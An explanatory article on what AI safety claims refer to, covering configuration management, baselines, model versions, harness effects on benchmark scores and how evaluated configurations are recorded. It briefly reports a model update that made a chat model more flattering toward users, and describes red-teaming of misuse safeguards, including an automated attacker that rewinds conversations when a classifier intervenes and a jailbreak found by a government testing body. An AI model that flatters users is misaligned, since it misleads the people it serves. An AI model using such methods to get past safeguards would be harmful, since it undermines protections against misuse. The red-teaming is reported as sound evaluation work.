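# What an AI Safety Claim Is About: Model Versions, Configuration Baselines and Evaluated Checkpoints

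## Claims, model versions and configuration baselines

In AI safety, an assurance claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated safety property under stated conditions. For example, a developer may state that its model refuses requests for help with nerve agents, or an outside auditor may certify that a chat service meets a content standard. With AI, it is hard to identify exactly which system a claim is about. A name like "GPT-4o" can refer to a file of numbers, an address that other software calls, an app or a group of related models, and what the name refers to can change from one week to the next. Engineers who build rockets and aircraft addressed a similar problem decades ago with configuration management, the practice of recording exactly what they built and tested.

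The final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard for assurance, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that the value of an unambiguously defined property stays within certain limits, with limited uncertainty, for a certain duration and under stated conditions. Assurance is "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Evidence is the data that supports the argument, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits.

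"This model is safe" has almost none of those parts. A hypothetical claim with most of them is "Until 31 December, the system complies with fewer than 1% of the requests in test set T when users call it with web search switched off, with 95% confidence." This claim still doesn't specify what "the system" is. A companion part of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), covers the assurance case, the document that argues from evidence to claim. It requires a mechanism to help ensure that each identifier in the case refers to something unambiguously defined, is a declared parameter or is a generally accepted term. Each item of evidence must also include its scope of applicability, and the people responsible must maintain the case as the system, its surroundings or its use changes.

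The 2025 vocabulary explicitly excludes services that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, and most of the AI models people use are such services. The definitions still help, but applying them to a hosted model extends the standard beyond its stated scope.

### What lies behind a model name

A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company, and users reach it over a network. The model itself is made up of trained numbers called weights, but the hosted system has many other components. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) includes in the configuration any component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation, such as weights, system prompts, hardware and routing.

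Suppose a user asks a chat app which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. The details and the order differ between providers, but a request typically goes something like this:

1. The app sends the question, the earlier conversation and a model name to the provider.
2. A router reads the name and picks a group of machines. The choice may depend on the user's region, account type or the time of day.
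3. Software places a system prompt, the provider's standing instructions, in front of the user's words. A retrieval component may add documents.
4. A misuse classifier, usually a smaller model that scores text for signs of harmful use, lets the request through or blocks it.
5. The serving software runs the weights on specialised chips, at some level of numerical precision, and builds the answer a fragment at a time. Inference parameters set, among other things, how much randomness goes into each choice.
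6. If the model calls a tool such as web search, the result goes back in and the previous step repeats.
7. A filter checks the answer, and the app displays it.

When a user gets a refusal, it may come from the model's weights, the system prompt, or a classifier that blocked the question before the model processed it. A refusal rate measured on the weights alone and one measured through an app therefore measure different things, even though both reports will probably name the same model.

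Configuration means everything on this path that can affect the behaviour in question. The serving stack, which runs the model and returns its answers, includes the hardware, serving software, routers and numerical precision. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful use, whether inside the model (trained refusals) or around it (classifiers, access rules). Tests often add a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions for the task.

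The words for versions need the same care, since people use "model" for all of the following:

- A checkpoint is the weights as saved at one point in training, whether or not the developer ever releases them. Example: the weights that a developer saves one Friday and lends to outside testers a month before launch.
- A snapshot is a released version that the provider says will not change, reachable under its own identifier. Example: gpt-4o-2024-08-06.
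- An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. Example: gpt-4o, which in the spring of 2026 led to the August 2024 snapshot according to OpenAI's documentation, as Ristea and Mavroudis report.
- A product is what the user meets, meaning one or more models with their prompts, safeguards, tools and routing. Example: ChatGPT.
- A model family is a group of models sold under one name. Example: GPT-4.1, which OpenAI offered in a full, a "mini" and a "nano" size.

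Pinning means calling a model by a snapshot's identifier instead of an alias. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the developer's published report on a model's evaluations and safeguards. A silent update is a change that affects users' results but that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date. Ristea and Mavroudis's main example of an unannounced change is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering without changing its name.

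### The five functions of configuration management

*Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications* traces configuration management to the American missile programme of the 1950s, whose staff found that they had prototype units in orbit but poor records of their part numbers and of the changes made to them. They could no longer inspect the units, so the records were their only way to know what was in orbit. A user of a hosted AI model is in a similar position, except that the provider can still access and change the model.

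The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-61A* defines configuration management as a process that keeps a product's performance and its functional and physical attributes consistent with its requirements, design and operational information throughout its life. The unit of work is the configuration item, one part of a configuration that someone identifies and changes under its own version number. SAE's *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019) divides the work into five functions, all of which apply in every phase of a product's life. NASA's *Configuration Management*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, goes through them one by one. (The count is partly convention. *Configuration Management*, a chapter of the defence textbook *Systems Engineering Fundamentals*, lists four and treats planning separately.)

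Planning means deciding who may change what, by which procedure, and when to hold audits. For a chat model, this would include deciding whether the safety team has to approve a new system prompt or the product team can ship one alone.

Identification selects the configuration items, gives each a unique identifier and documents its attributes. This step requires most of the judgement. According to the textbook chapter, a part that becomes its own item needs separate specifications, formal approval of changes, separate records, separate qualification testing, and its own reviews and audits. That is too much work to do for every bolt, but a part without its own identifier can change without the record showing it. If a developer versions its weights but not its misuse classifier, two quite different systems will look identical in the record.

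Change control is the process for approving proposed changes. *Configuration Management*, guidance from the US Federal Highway Administration for traffic systems, lists the steps: identify the change; evaluate its impact; approve, reject or defer it; update the baseline; and notify the people it affects. Engineers also have a formal way to depart temporarily from the approved configuration without changing it. In US defence contracts, a deviation is written permission, granted before manufacture, to miss a requirement for a set number of units or a set period. An AI provider that switches off a classifier for one trusted customer is doing something similar, though it may not record the exception.

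Status accounting keeps a running record of the approved documents, the state of each proposed change and the configuration of every unit, including units already in service. A provider with such a record could look up, for example, which classifier version was deployed for European users on 3 March.

A functional configuration audit checks that test evidence shows an item does what its specification requires, and a physical configuration audit checks that the item as built matches the documents that describe it.

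### Baselines

All five functions depend on a baseline, which is an agreed record of a configuration at one moment. People measure and approve later changes against it. *Configuration Baselines* (Metcalf, Hallenbeck and colleagues) recommends that baselines be immutable. An approved change produces a new baseline, and the old one stays on file so that last year's test report still refers to a configuration on record. FHWA warns that the word "baseline" means little unless one says what kind of agreement it records.

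Engineering standards mostly distinguish three kinds of configuration baseline. The functional baseline records what the whole system must do and how to verify it. The allocated baseline divides those requirements among the system's main parts. The product baseline describes the design in enough detail to build it and specifies the acceptance tests each unit must pass.

The textbook chapter uses an aircraft-style engine to show how the baselines interact. The functional baseline includes power and thrust, while the allocated baseline requires the turbine assembly to withstand a certain continuous operating temperature. Suppose the only affordable turbine cannot withstand that temperature. Lowering the requirement may reduce thrust, because the turbine would run cooler, so the engineers must also review the effect on the functional baseline. If the change affects that baseline too, the highest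 affected level must approve it.

The same structure applies to a hypothetical chat service. Its functional baseline might require the service to comply with fewer than 1% of the requests in a fixed set about nerve agents, and name the test. The allocated baseline might require the misuse classifier to catch 90% of those requests and rely on the model's trained refusals for the rest. The product baseline would list a specific set of weights, system prompt version 12, classifier version 3, the inference parameters and the serving software. If the team swaps in a faster classifier that catches only 70%, the service may no longer meet the 1% requirement even though the weights haven't changed, which is the same problem as in the turbine example.

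Someone reading a safety claim needs the product baseline, because many different builds could satisfy the functional baseline, but a test result comes from just one of them. A release announcement that repeats the requirement ("our assistant refuses dangerous chemistry questions") and cites a test gives the functional baseline but doesn't identify the build the testers used. NASA also keeps a fourth record, the as-deployed baseline, which it sets at the review before operations begin. This record is awkward to keep for a hosted model, since deployment is not a single event and different users may get different builds on the same day.

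### Bound and unbound claims

Configuration management lets a developer describe a system, but it does not guarantee that people who use the public name will reach the system described. Ristea and Mavroudis, two computer security researchers in London, treat this problem formally.

The claim that a system has property P can be split into two assertions. The substantive assertion is that somebody evaluated some configuration and that configuration had P. The referential assertion is that people who later use the system under the same name, in the circumstances the claim is meant for, reach that same configuration. Safety evaluators put nearly all their effort into the substantive assertion and tend to take the referential one for granted.

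The formal account needs a few symbols. Let i be an identifier, for instance a model name. Let S be the set of system configurations that matter for the kind of claim at issue. A resolution r is a mapping that takes an identifier to a configuration in S, or to the symbol ⊥ if the identifier leads nowhere. What a hosted model's name leads to can depend on the context c of the request (the time, the user, the region, the type of account), so they write

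r(i; c) = s

which reads: under resolution r, identifier i leads in context c to configuration s.

The identifier i is stable over a range of contexts C, such as "all European users during 2026", if r(i; c) gives the same s for every c in C. The notation for this is stable(r, i, C). Stability depends on all three arguments. For example, the same identifier can be stable for one user during one afternoon but unstable across two regions over a year.

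A claim is bound if its identifier lets a later reader recover the configuration that was evaluated. Formally, a claim about the system named i, meant for use in C, is bound if stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) ≠ ⊥, and unbound otherwise. The second condition is needed because a name that always resolves to nothing also counts as stable.

The formal definition of stability requires the same configuration every time, but in the accompanying prose, a resolution fails only when the identifier leads to "more than one materially different configuration". Moving the service to another data centre might violate the formal definition but not the prose version. The prose version seems more workable, but someone has to decide which differences are material, and that depends on the claim. A change in numerical precision may be irrelevant to whether a model accepts images but quite relevant to a refusal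 rate close to its limit.

A claim can also be bound without anyone outside the provider being able to tell. If a provider leaves a snapshot and everything around it unchanged for a year, claims about the snapshot are bound for that year. But outside readers have access only to outputs, documentation and whatever metadata the provider sends, so they have to trust the provider about the rest.

Ristea and Mavroudis compare this with Git, the system that most programmers use to track versions of their code. Git has several ways to name a version, and they differ in how much a later reader can rely on them.

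| Git name | What it leads to | What keeps it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, e.g. "main" | The newest commit (saved version) on that line of work | Nothing; it is meant to move |
| Tag, e.g. "v1.4.2" | A version that someone marked, often a release | Convention; people can move or delete it |
| Commit hash | One exact version | The hash is computed from the content, so different content has a different hash |

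An alias behaves like a Git branch. A dated snapshot is closer to a tag, and users rely on the provider's promise not to change it. An ordinary model name has no equivalent of a commit hash, which anyone holding the content can recompute and check. Programmers want "main" to move, and most users of a chat app presumably want the latest model. But it is a problem when someone reports a safety finding under an alias and expects it to still apply after the alias moves to a different model.

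Suppose a developer gives an auditor early access to a model, and the auditor correctly reports that it complied with 1% of a set of dangerous requests. The developer then launches a model under the same name. A hospital considering the service reads the report and needs to know whether the launched system is the audited one. The shared name is not enough to establish this, because the developer may have trained the weights for another two weeks, changed the system prompt, or changed nothing. The hospital therefore cannot tell whether the auditor's finding applies to the system it would be buying. A bridging test, run on both the evaluated and the released version to see whether earlier results carry over, would help, but only someone who still has access to both can run it.

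Suppose that the hospital repeats the auditor's test and gets 6%. If the identifier is stable, either the original result was wrong or the two tests differ in method. If the identifier is unstable, the system may also have changed, and the hospital cannot distinguish this from the other two explanations. So the second measurement does not refute the audit, and a result of 1% would not have confirmed it either. A false claim bound to a configuration is in some ways better than an unbound one, because a later tester can test the same configuration and show that the claim is false.

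According to Ristea and Mavroudis, when identifiers are unstable, an auditor or regulator can either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly one with an uncertified system. Both options are burdensome, and between scheduled audits no one can be sure that the certificate applies to the system in service.

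## Choosing what the claim attaches to: weights, API name, product or model family

A safety claim can be about a model's weights, an API name (the identifier other software uses to call the model), a product or a model family. The choice determines which tests count as evidence, who can repeat them and which changes mean the claim no longer applies. A regulator and a hospital may need different claims about the same chat service, because the regulator may worry that someone will steal the weights, while the hospital cares about the answers its patients get in everyday use.

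### Weights

A claim about weights covers what the trained parameters can do, whatever system they run in. Weights are therefore the right unit for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as "this model can't guide a chemistry undergraduate through making a nerve agent." Classifiers and access rules don't help once someone has copied the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that a determined state attacker with enough resources could have a significant chance of reaching the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

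No test shows directly that weights lack a capability. Testers can only try hard to bring it out, which is called elicitation. They remove the trained refusals, supply tools, write good prompts and allow many attempts. Afterwards, they can truthfully claim only that the weights did not reach the limit under that much effort, so the evidence has to describe the effort as well as give the scores.

Only the developer and the testers it invites can check a claim about a closed model's weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can check the claim, using a hash of the file to confirm that they have the right weights. The claim no longer applies after further training, because that produces different weights. If someone finds a better harness, "The weights did not reach the limit with harness H" stays true, but it is no longer a good reason to believe that they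 can't reach it.

### Scores belong to a model and its harness

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. Humans can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model had a best score of 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

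The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The gap between the harnesses depends heavily on how much reasoning effort the tester asks for:

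| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the effort setting moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly affected it in the Provider Adapter. The technology news site TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, noted that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

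Both scores are correct. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different developers on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Someone setting a dangerous-capability limit should want the higher score, since an attacker will presumably use the best harness available. A tester using a harness as bare as the Standard one could miss much of a dangerous capability.

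OpenAI had already complained about this in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder, a technology news outlet. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes runs in the company's own harness. In one of the games there, Sol solved all six levels, while no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first. OpenAI argued that benchmarks never measure only the model. ARC Prize replied that official scores use standardised conditions, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

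OpenAI's argument seems right, but it should also apply to OpenAI's own announcements. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that does not name the harness. News outlets then mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it did so too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. ARC Prize now reports the two conditions under separate labels and notes the difference in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

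The effect isn't always this large. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a command-line coding test, the benchmark's maintainer, Harbor, measured 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the mini-SWE-agent harness. Anthropic ran the same configuration on its own machines and got 83%, and the model scored 83.4% with OpenAI's Codex harness. Nobody could have known this without running the tests, so a score without its harness and effort setting is incomplete even when the harness turns out to matter little.

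Whether a behavioural claim such as "the model doesn't flatter its users" is true also depends on the system prompt, tools and harness, so the claim should name all three.

### API names

A claim about an API name can be as modest as "requests to this identifier, with these settings and between these dates, produced these results." The evidence is a log of the calls. For a closed model, this is the easiest kind of claim for outsiders to check, because any paying customer can send the same requests. The claim lapses when the provider retires the identifier, points an alias at a different snapshot, or makes some other change behind the name, which customers may not notice.

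The system prompt that a customer sends with the API name can matter as much as the name. Anthropic tested Fable 5 in simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. Through the API without a system prompt, the model responded appropriately throughout in 58% of conversations (±14 percentage points). With a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, the figure was 96% (±6 points). A hospital that uses the API with its own system prompt therefore can't cite the 96% for its deployment and would have to run the conversations with that prompt.

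An API name works well for claims by developers who build on someone else's model, because they control the prompt, the tools and the parameters and can repeat their tests whenever they like. It works poorly for claims that a model's dangerous capabilities are below some limit, because a low score may be due to a classifier rather than the model.

### Products

A misuse-safeguard claim is about the product, since many of the safeguards exist only there, and its evidence comes from attacks on the complete system. To test Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without trained refusals. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get the target to complete a short offensive task, and it could rewind the conversation whenever a classifier intervened. It succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Claude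 Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7, both of which had their ordinary cyber safeguards.

Outsiders can check product claims only in part. They can try to break the safeguards, but they can't see which component stopped them, and a provider may suspend their accounts for trying. Invited testers face fewer limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and within a few hours found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. These results were interim, and testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model.

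Safety claims about products go out of date quickly. Anthropic describes its Fable 5 results on harmful requests as a "point-in-time snapshot as of early June 2026", because system prompts and classifiers differ between surfaces (such as the website and the API) and change on a different schedule from the models. A newly discovered jailbreak can also undermine a claim even if the product hasn't changed. A product claim therefore needs a date and the name of the surface.

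### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one set of weights, two configurations

In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to vetted partners who defend critical software. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra classifiers that react to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on building frontier AI models. One system card covers both, and Anthropic chose for each evaluation which of the two to test. The claims in it therefore have quite different reach:

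| Claim | What Anthropic tested | Which name it holds for |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not cross the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mythos 5, and partly an earlier version without trained refusals | Both, as an upper limit |
| It writes a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of trials | Mythos 5 with safeguards off | Mythos 5 |
| It gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8 | How consistently Fable 5's classifiers react | Fable 5 |
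| Its alignment is roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 | Mainly Mythos 5 without the added safeguards | Mythos 5; Fable 5 only in part |
| It responds appropriately in 96% of conversations about suicide | Fable 5 with the claude.ai prompt | Fable 5 on claude.ai |

Upper limits on capability carry over from Mythos 5 to Fable 5 because the extra safeguards mostly reduce capability. If the bare weights can't replace a world-class weapons expert, then the same weights with some requests blocked or sent to a weaker model probably can't either. Scores don't carry over in the same way, and not every kind of safety does either. When Anthropic tested single harmful requests across 16 policy areas without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 97.09%, a difference within the margins of error. The extra classifiers cover only a few subjects, so they presumably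 had little effect on most of this test.

The cyber claim for Fable 5 is an inference. Anthropic reports no cyber capability scores for it, but argues that its classifiers trigger so consistently that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when they do. Without the handover, Fable 5 is much stronger than Opus 4.8, which produced a working Firefox exploit in only 8.8% of trials. On ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests how far a model gets in exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Fable 5 may do useful work in those turns, and a measured score would show how much better than the flagging rate does.

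Some of the evidence about the safeguards also comes from a different model. In a public competition, participants made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found two jailbreaks, each for one specific task. The private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Anthropic believes the two sets of defences are similar but says they aren't identical, because the first stage is a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activations, and Anthropic trains a separate probe for each model. A claim about these safeguards would therefore no longer apply if the weights changed, even if the rest of the product stayed the same.

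### What happens to a flagged request

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the result depends on where the user sent it. On the website and in the desktop and mobile apps, the request goes to the most recent Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user sees a notice naming the model. The Messages API, the interface for developers, blocks the request by default and returns a reason. A developer can choose automatic fallback instead, and then the response records that another model answered. The same question to "Fable 5" may therefore produce a refusal for one customer and an Opus answer for another. A tester measuring refusals has to record the fallback setting and which model wrote each answer.

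Anthropic describes Fable 5's overall behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. An automated investigator tried to elicit misuse in about 440 investigations with safeguards on, and requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in more than half of the transcripts. Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8, but this result comes from the two models and the classifiers working together, so it would be wrong to credit it to the Mythos 5 weights.

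Nor can a reader calculate the behaviour of the mixture from its parts. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus partway through. If those trials simply scored what Opus usually scores, Fable 5 should reach

0.791 × 88 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9%.

The product actually scored 84.3%. The flagged tasks may be harder than average, switching models mid-task may hurt performance, or the gap may be partly noise. Whatever the cause, someone had to test the product to learn its score.

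The fallback rule is also a problem because "the most recent Opus model" can change. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) puts the model's cyber capabilities above those of Opus 4.8 and below those of Mythos 5. If Fable 5's fallback followed the stated rule, the claim that Fable 5 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8 lost its basis that day, even if Fable 5's weights and classifiers did not change. How much this matters depends on Opus 5's safeguards, which Anthropic says match Fable 5's except that they permit searching source code for vulnerabilities. Either way, the claim should specify the fallback model's version number and Fable 5's classifiers, which Anthropic had already changed two days after launch.

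A summary can also fail to distinguish the two names. The successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also share a card, in which Anthropic says both have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released. The next comparison, with Opus 5, covers only Mythos 5.1. If Fable 5.1 has classifiers like those of Fable 5, the claim about both models describes the underlying weights, not what most Fable 5.1 users will get.

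### Model families and the GPT-5.4 Pro dispute

A claim about a model family has to hold for every member, and the simplest way to support it is to test them all. The alternative is to test the most capable member and argue that the others can't do more. This works better for capability limits than for safeguards, since a smaller model could be less capable at chemistry and still have refusals that are easier to bypass. Customers can test the members they have access to, but usually only the developer knows whether two variants share weights. The claim lapses, or at least needs a new argument, each time the developer adds a member.

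OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) (SOTA means "state of the art"), Parv Mahajan and a co-author complained that OpenAI had published a system card only for Thinking. They thought Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of work relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research. On BrowseComp, which tests how well models find information on the web, Pro scored 89.3%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (85.9%) and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (84.0%).

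They had found the problem by accident. During another evaluation, they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did noticeably better than they expected. They looked for published safety results to compare with theirs, but GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either.

A commenter replied that Pro models probably use the same weights as the Thinking models, with scaffolding (software around the model) that generates several lines of reasoning and selects the best. The critics agreed this was likely and corrected their post. They acknowledged that Pro models had lacked separate cards since o3-pro and that others had raised the issue before. Their title is stronger than their evidence, because they looked for public evaluations and could not rule out internal ones. They also thought Pro was highly unlikely to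 pose catastrophic risks, largely because OpenAI's other safeguards, such as its classifiers for weapons-related requests, would still apply.

The argument for covering Pro with the family's card is that Pro and the Thinking model share the same weights. Tests of the Thinking model should already establish that it is safe to deploy even when a malicious user builds scaffolding around it, and OpenAI's own scaffolding is one example of that. The commenter took this to be OpenAI's view. Outsiders can imitate Pro fairly closely by sending a question to the Thinking model many times and having a model pick the best answer. A developer that had to publish a new card for every such arrangement would spend a lot of effort retesting the same weights.

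The critics replied that people use the whole system, not just the weights. OpenAI lists Pro separately in its API, charges much more for it and advertises its higher performance, so it evidently believes the scaffolding adds something. They also cited the GPT-5 card, which they quote as saying that OpenAI ran its biological evaluations on the Pro version too, because running several lines of reasoning in parallel can raise scores and the ordinary version was already close to the "High" threshold.

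OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-5 suggests a way to decide such cases. Suppose the tested variant scores p on a dangerous-capability test, the limit is L, and the new scaffolding can add at most d. The family's card covers the new variant if p + d < L. A rough estimate of d is enough when the model is far below the limit, but when it is close, someone has to run the test on the variant itself. In the Astra results, a change of harness added 37 points to the model's best score, so it is risky to assume that d is small.

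By this standard, shared weights alone don't justify leaving Pro out of the card, but a complete second card is probably unnecessary. In perhaps a page, OpenAI could have confirmed that the weights are the same, said whether its tests of Thinking used comparable parallel reasoning, and reported Pro's scores on any test where Thinking came near a limit.

Developers also use claims about one model to support claims about another with different weights. Anthropic bases its assessment of very low alignment risk for Opus 5 partly on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as very low risk. For chemical and biological weapons, it compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5. This is the better choice because the comparison should be with the weights, not with a product that blocks the relevant questions. Anthropic also says that if a model doesn't advance the frontier,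 it may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much the model helps human participants. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim about one model depend on the claim about another. If someone later showed that Mythos 5 does cross the threshold for novel weapons, the argument for Opus 5 would lose much of its support, even though Opus 5 had not changed.

### Matching claims to units

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) proposes that anyone who submits a paper with frontier AI safety claims to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, should attach an inventory of those claims. For each claim, they would state its scope, list the material a reader needs to evaluate it, and note any uncertainty from changed checkpoints, changes in deployment or the choice of elicitation. An inventory would work just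 as well in a system card. A card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, would state beside each claim which of the two names it covers.

However, Vishwarupe and colleagues' own list of required material includes a model version for only some claims. Their examples include a version identifier for the claim that a model refuses harmful prompts and a checkpoint for claims about resistance to jailbreaks. For summaries of outside red-teaming and for overall risk judgements, they list the protocol, scope and scoring criteria but no version. These are the claims that people most often repeat with only the model's name, so they need an identifier at least as much.

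The table gives the unit that fits each common type of claim.

| Claim | Attach it to | Evidence | Who can check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It can't do X," where X is dangerous | The weights, under a described level of elicitation | Tests without safeguards, using the strongest harness available | The developer and invited testers; anyone, if the weights are public | Further training; a harness that gets much more out of the model |
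| "It scores Y on benchmark Z" | The weights with a named harness and effort setting | The benchmark run and its settings | Anyone with access to the model and the harness | A change to any of these; a correction to the benchmark |
| "It behaves well in situation S" | The weights with their system prompt, tools and harness | Repeated conversations or tasks in that setup | Customers who can reproduce the setup | A new snapshot, prompt or set of tools |
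| "Our application meets requirement R" | The API snapshot with the application's own prompt and fallback setting | The application developer's logged tests | The application developer; other customers, if they have the prompt | Retirement of the snapshot; changes behind the name or in the application |
| "Its safeguards stop misuse M" | The product on a named surface and date, including any fallback model | Attacks on the complete system | Invited testers; outsiders in part | Changes to weights, classifiers, prompts or routing; a new jailbreak |
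| "No model in this family exceeds limit L" | A list of the family's members | Tests of every member, or of the strongest with a margin for added scaffolding | The developer; customers in part | A new member or stronger scaffolding; loss of a result that the claim borrows |

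## Recording the configuration that was evaluated

A baseline record for an evaluation describes the tested system in enough detail for someone else to set it up again. It is best written just before the test and from the running system, because the design documents may be out of date. The testers then add their method and results, and an authorized person approves the record.

### Choosing the items

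A part of the configuration belongs in the record if changing it could change the test result. The colour of the send button in a chat app can't change a refusal rate, but the customer's billing plan might, because a router may send free and paying users to different models. If nobody knows whether a part matters, it is safer to include it, since doing so adds only a line to the record.

Making a part a configuration item adds work, because the part then needs its own version number, reviews and tests. *MIL-HDBK-61A* has no fixed rules for when to do this. Its checklist includes whether the part performs a safety-critical function, whether engineers can test it independently and whether it connects to an item that another design group controls. A single overriding "yes" may be enough to justify making the part a configuration item. The handbook also warns that having too many items can fragment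 the system's description and make the system harder for managers to understand. For an AI system, a reasonable compromise is to give a part its own version number if it can change while the rest stays the same. For example, a misuse classifier that the safety team updates every week needs its own number, while a tokenizer that only ever ships with the weights can share theirs.

Some parts of a configuration shouldn't, in theory, affect the result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters and a small "drafter" that speeds it up by proposing several tokens (fragments of text) for the main model to check. With the right checking rule, each possible answer is exactly as likely as it would be without the drafter. The record should still include the drafter, because the checking software could have a bug.

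For a typical chat system, the items are:

- Weights: the version name and a cryptographic hash of every file. If the served copy is a conversion, the record also needs the hash of the original.
- Numerical precision: the format, the layers it applies to, and how the developer made the conversion. "4-bit" is too vague. In Beam's 4-bit version, only the "experts", the blocks of the network that the model switches between, are at 4 bits, and the attention layers stay at 16.
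- Tokenizer and chat template: the tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the template adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A template can also insert the date. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, fixed the date in Llama's template to keep runs comparable.
- System prompt: the full text or its hash, including anything that software fills in, such as the user's location.
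- Reasoning effort and sampling settings: the effort level, the temperature (how much randomness goes into each choice of token), any other limits on that choice, and the maximum length of a reply.
- Tools and harness: versions, permissions, and the number of turns and attempts.
- Retrieval: the document collection and its date. Nobody can freeze live web search, so testers should save the results that the model received.
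- Classifiers: the version, the score at which each one intervenes, and what it does then.
- Router and fallback rules: which requests go to which model, with the fallback model's snapshot.
- Serving software and hardware: the software version, the type and number of chips, and any setting that makes results repeatable.

The record should have a separate part for the test method. For a claim about refusals, Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for the prompt set, the protocol for judging answers and the scoring rubric. The judge can affect the result more than anything in the system. In one of Kaya's tests, a judge model found harmful content in 21% of a model's replies, while a human who read a sample estimated 38%. Much of the gap came from replies that the 128-token limit had cut off just as the model was starting to comply, so the limit affected the result too.

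A method note can be short. The note for a comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 200 questions per task, five random seeds, version 0.23 of the vLLM serving software, and identical prompts, decoding settings and scorers. It also records that the 4-bit copy used the base Llama model's chat template, which someone repeating the test could easily miss.

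### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same number, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who receives a copy of the weights can therefore compute the hash and compare it with the one in the record. Large models come in many files (Beam's 16-bit weights take up 934 GiB), so the developer hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and hashes the manifest.

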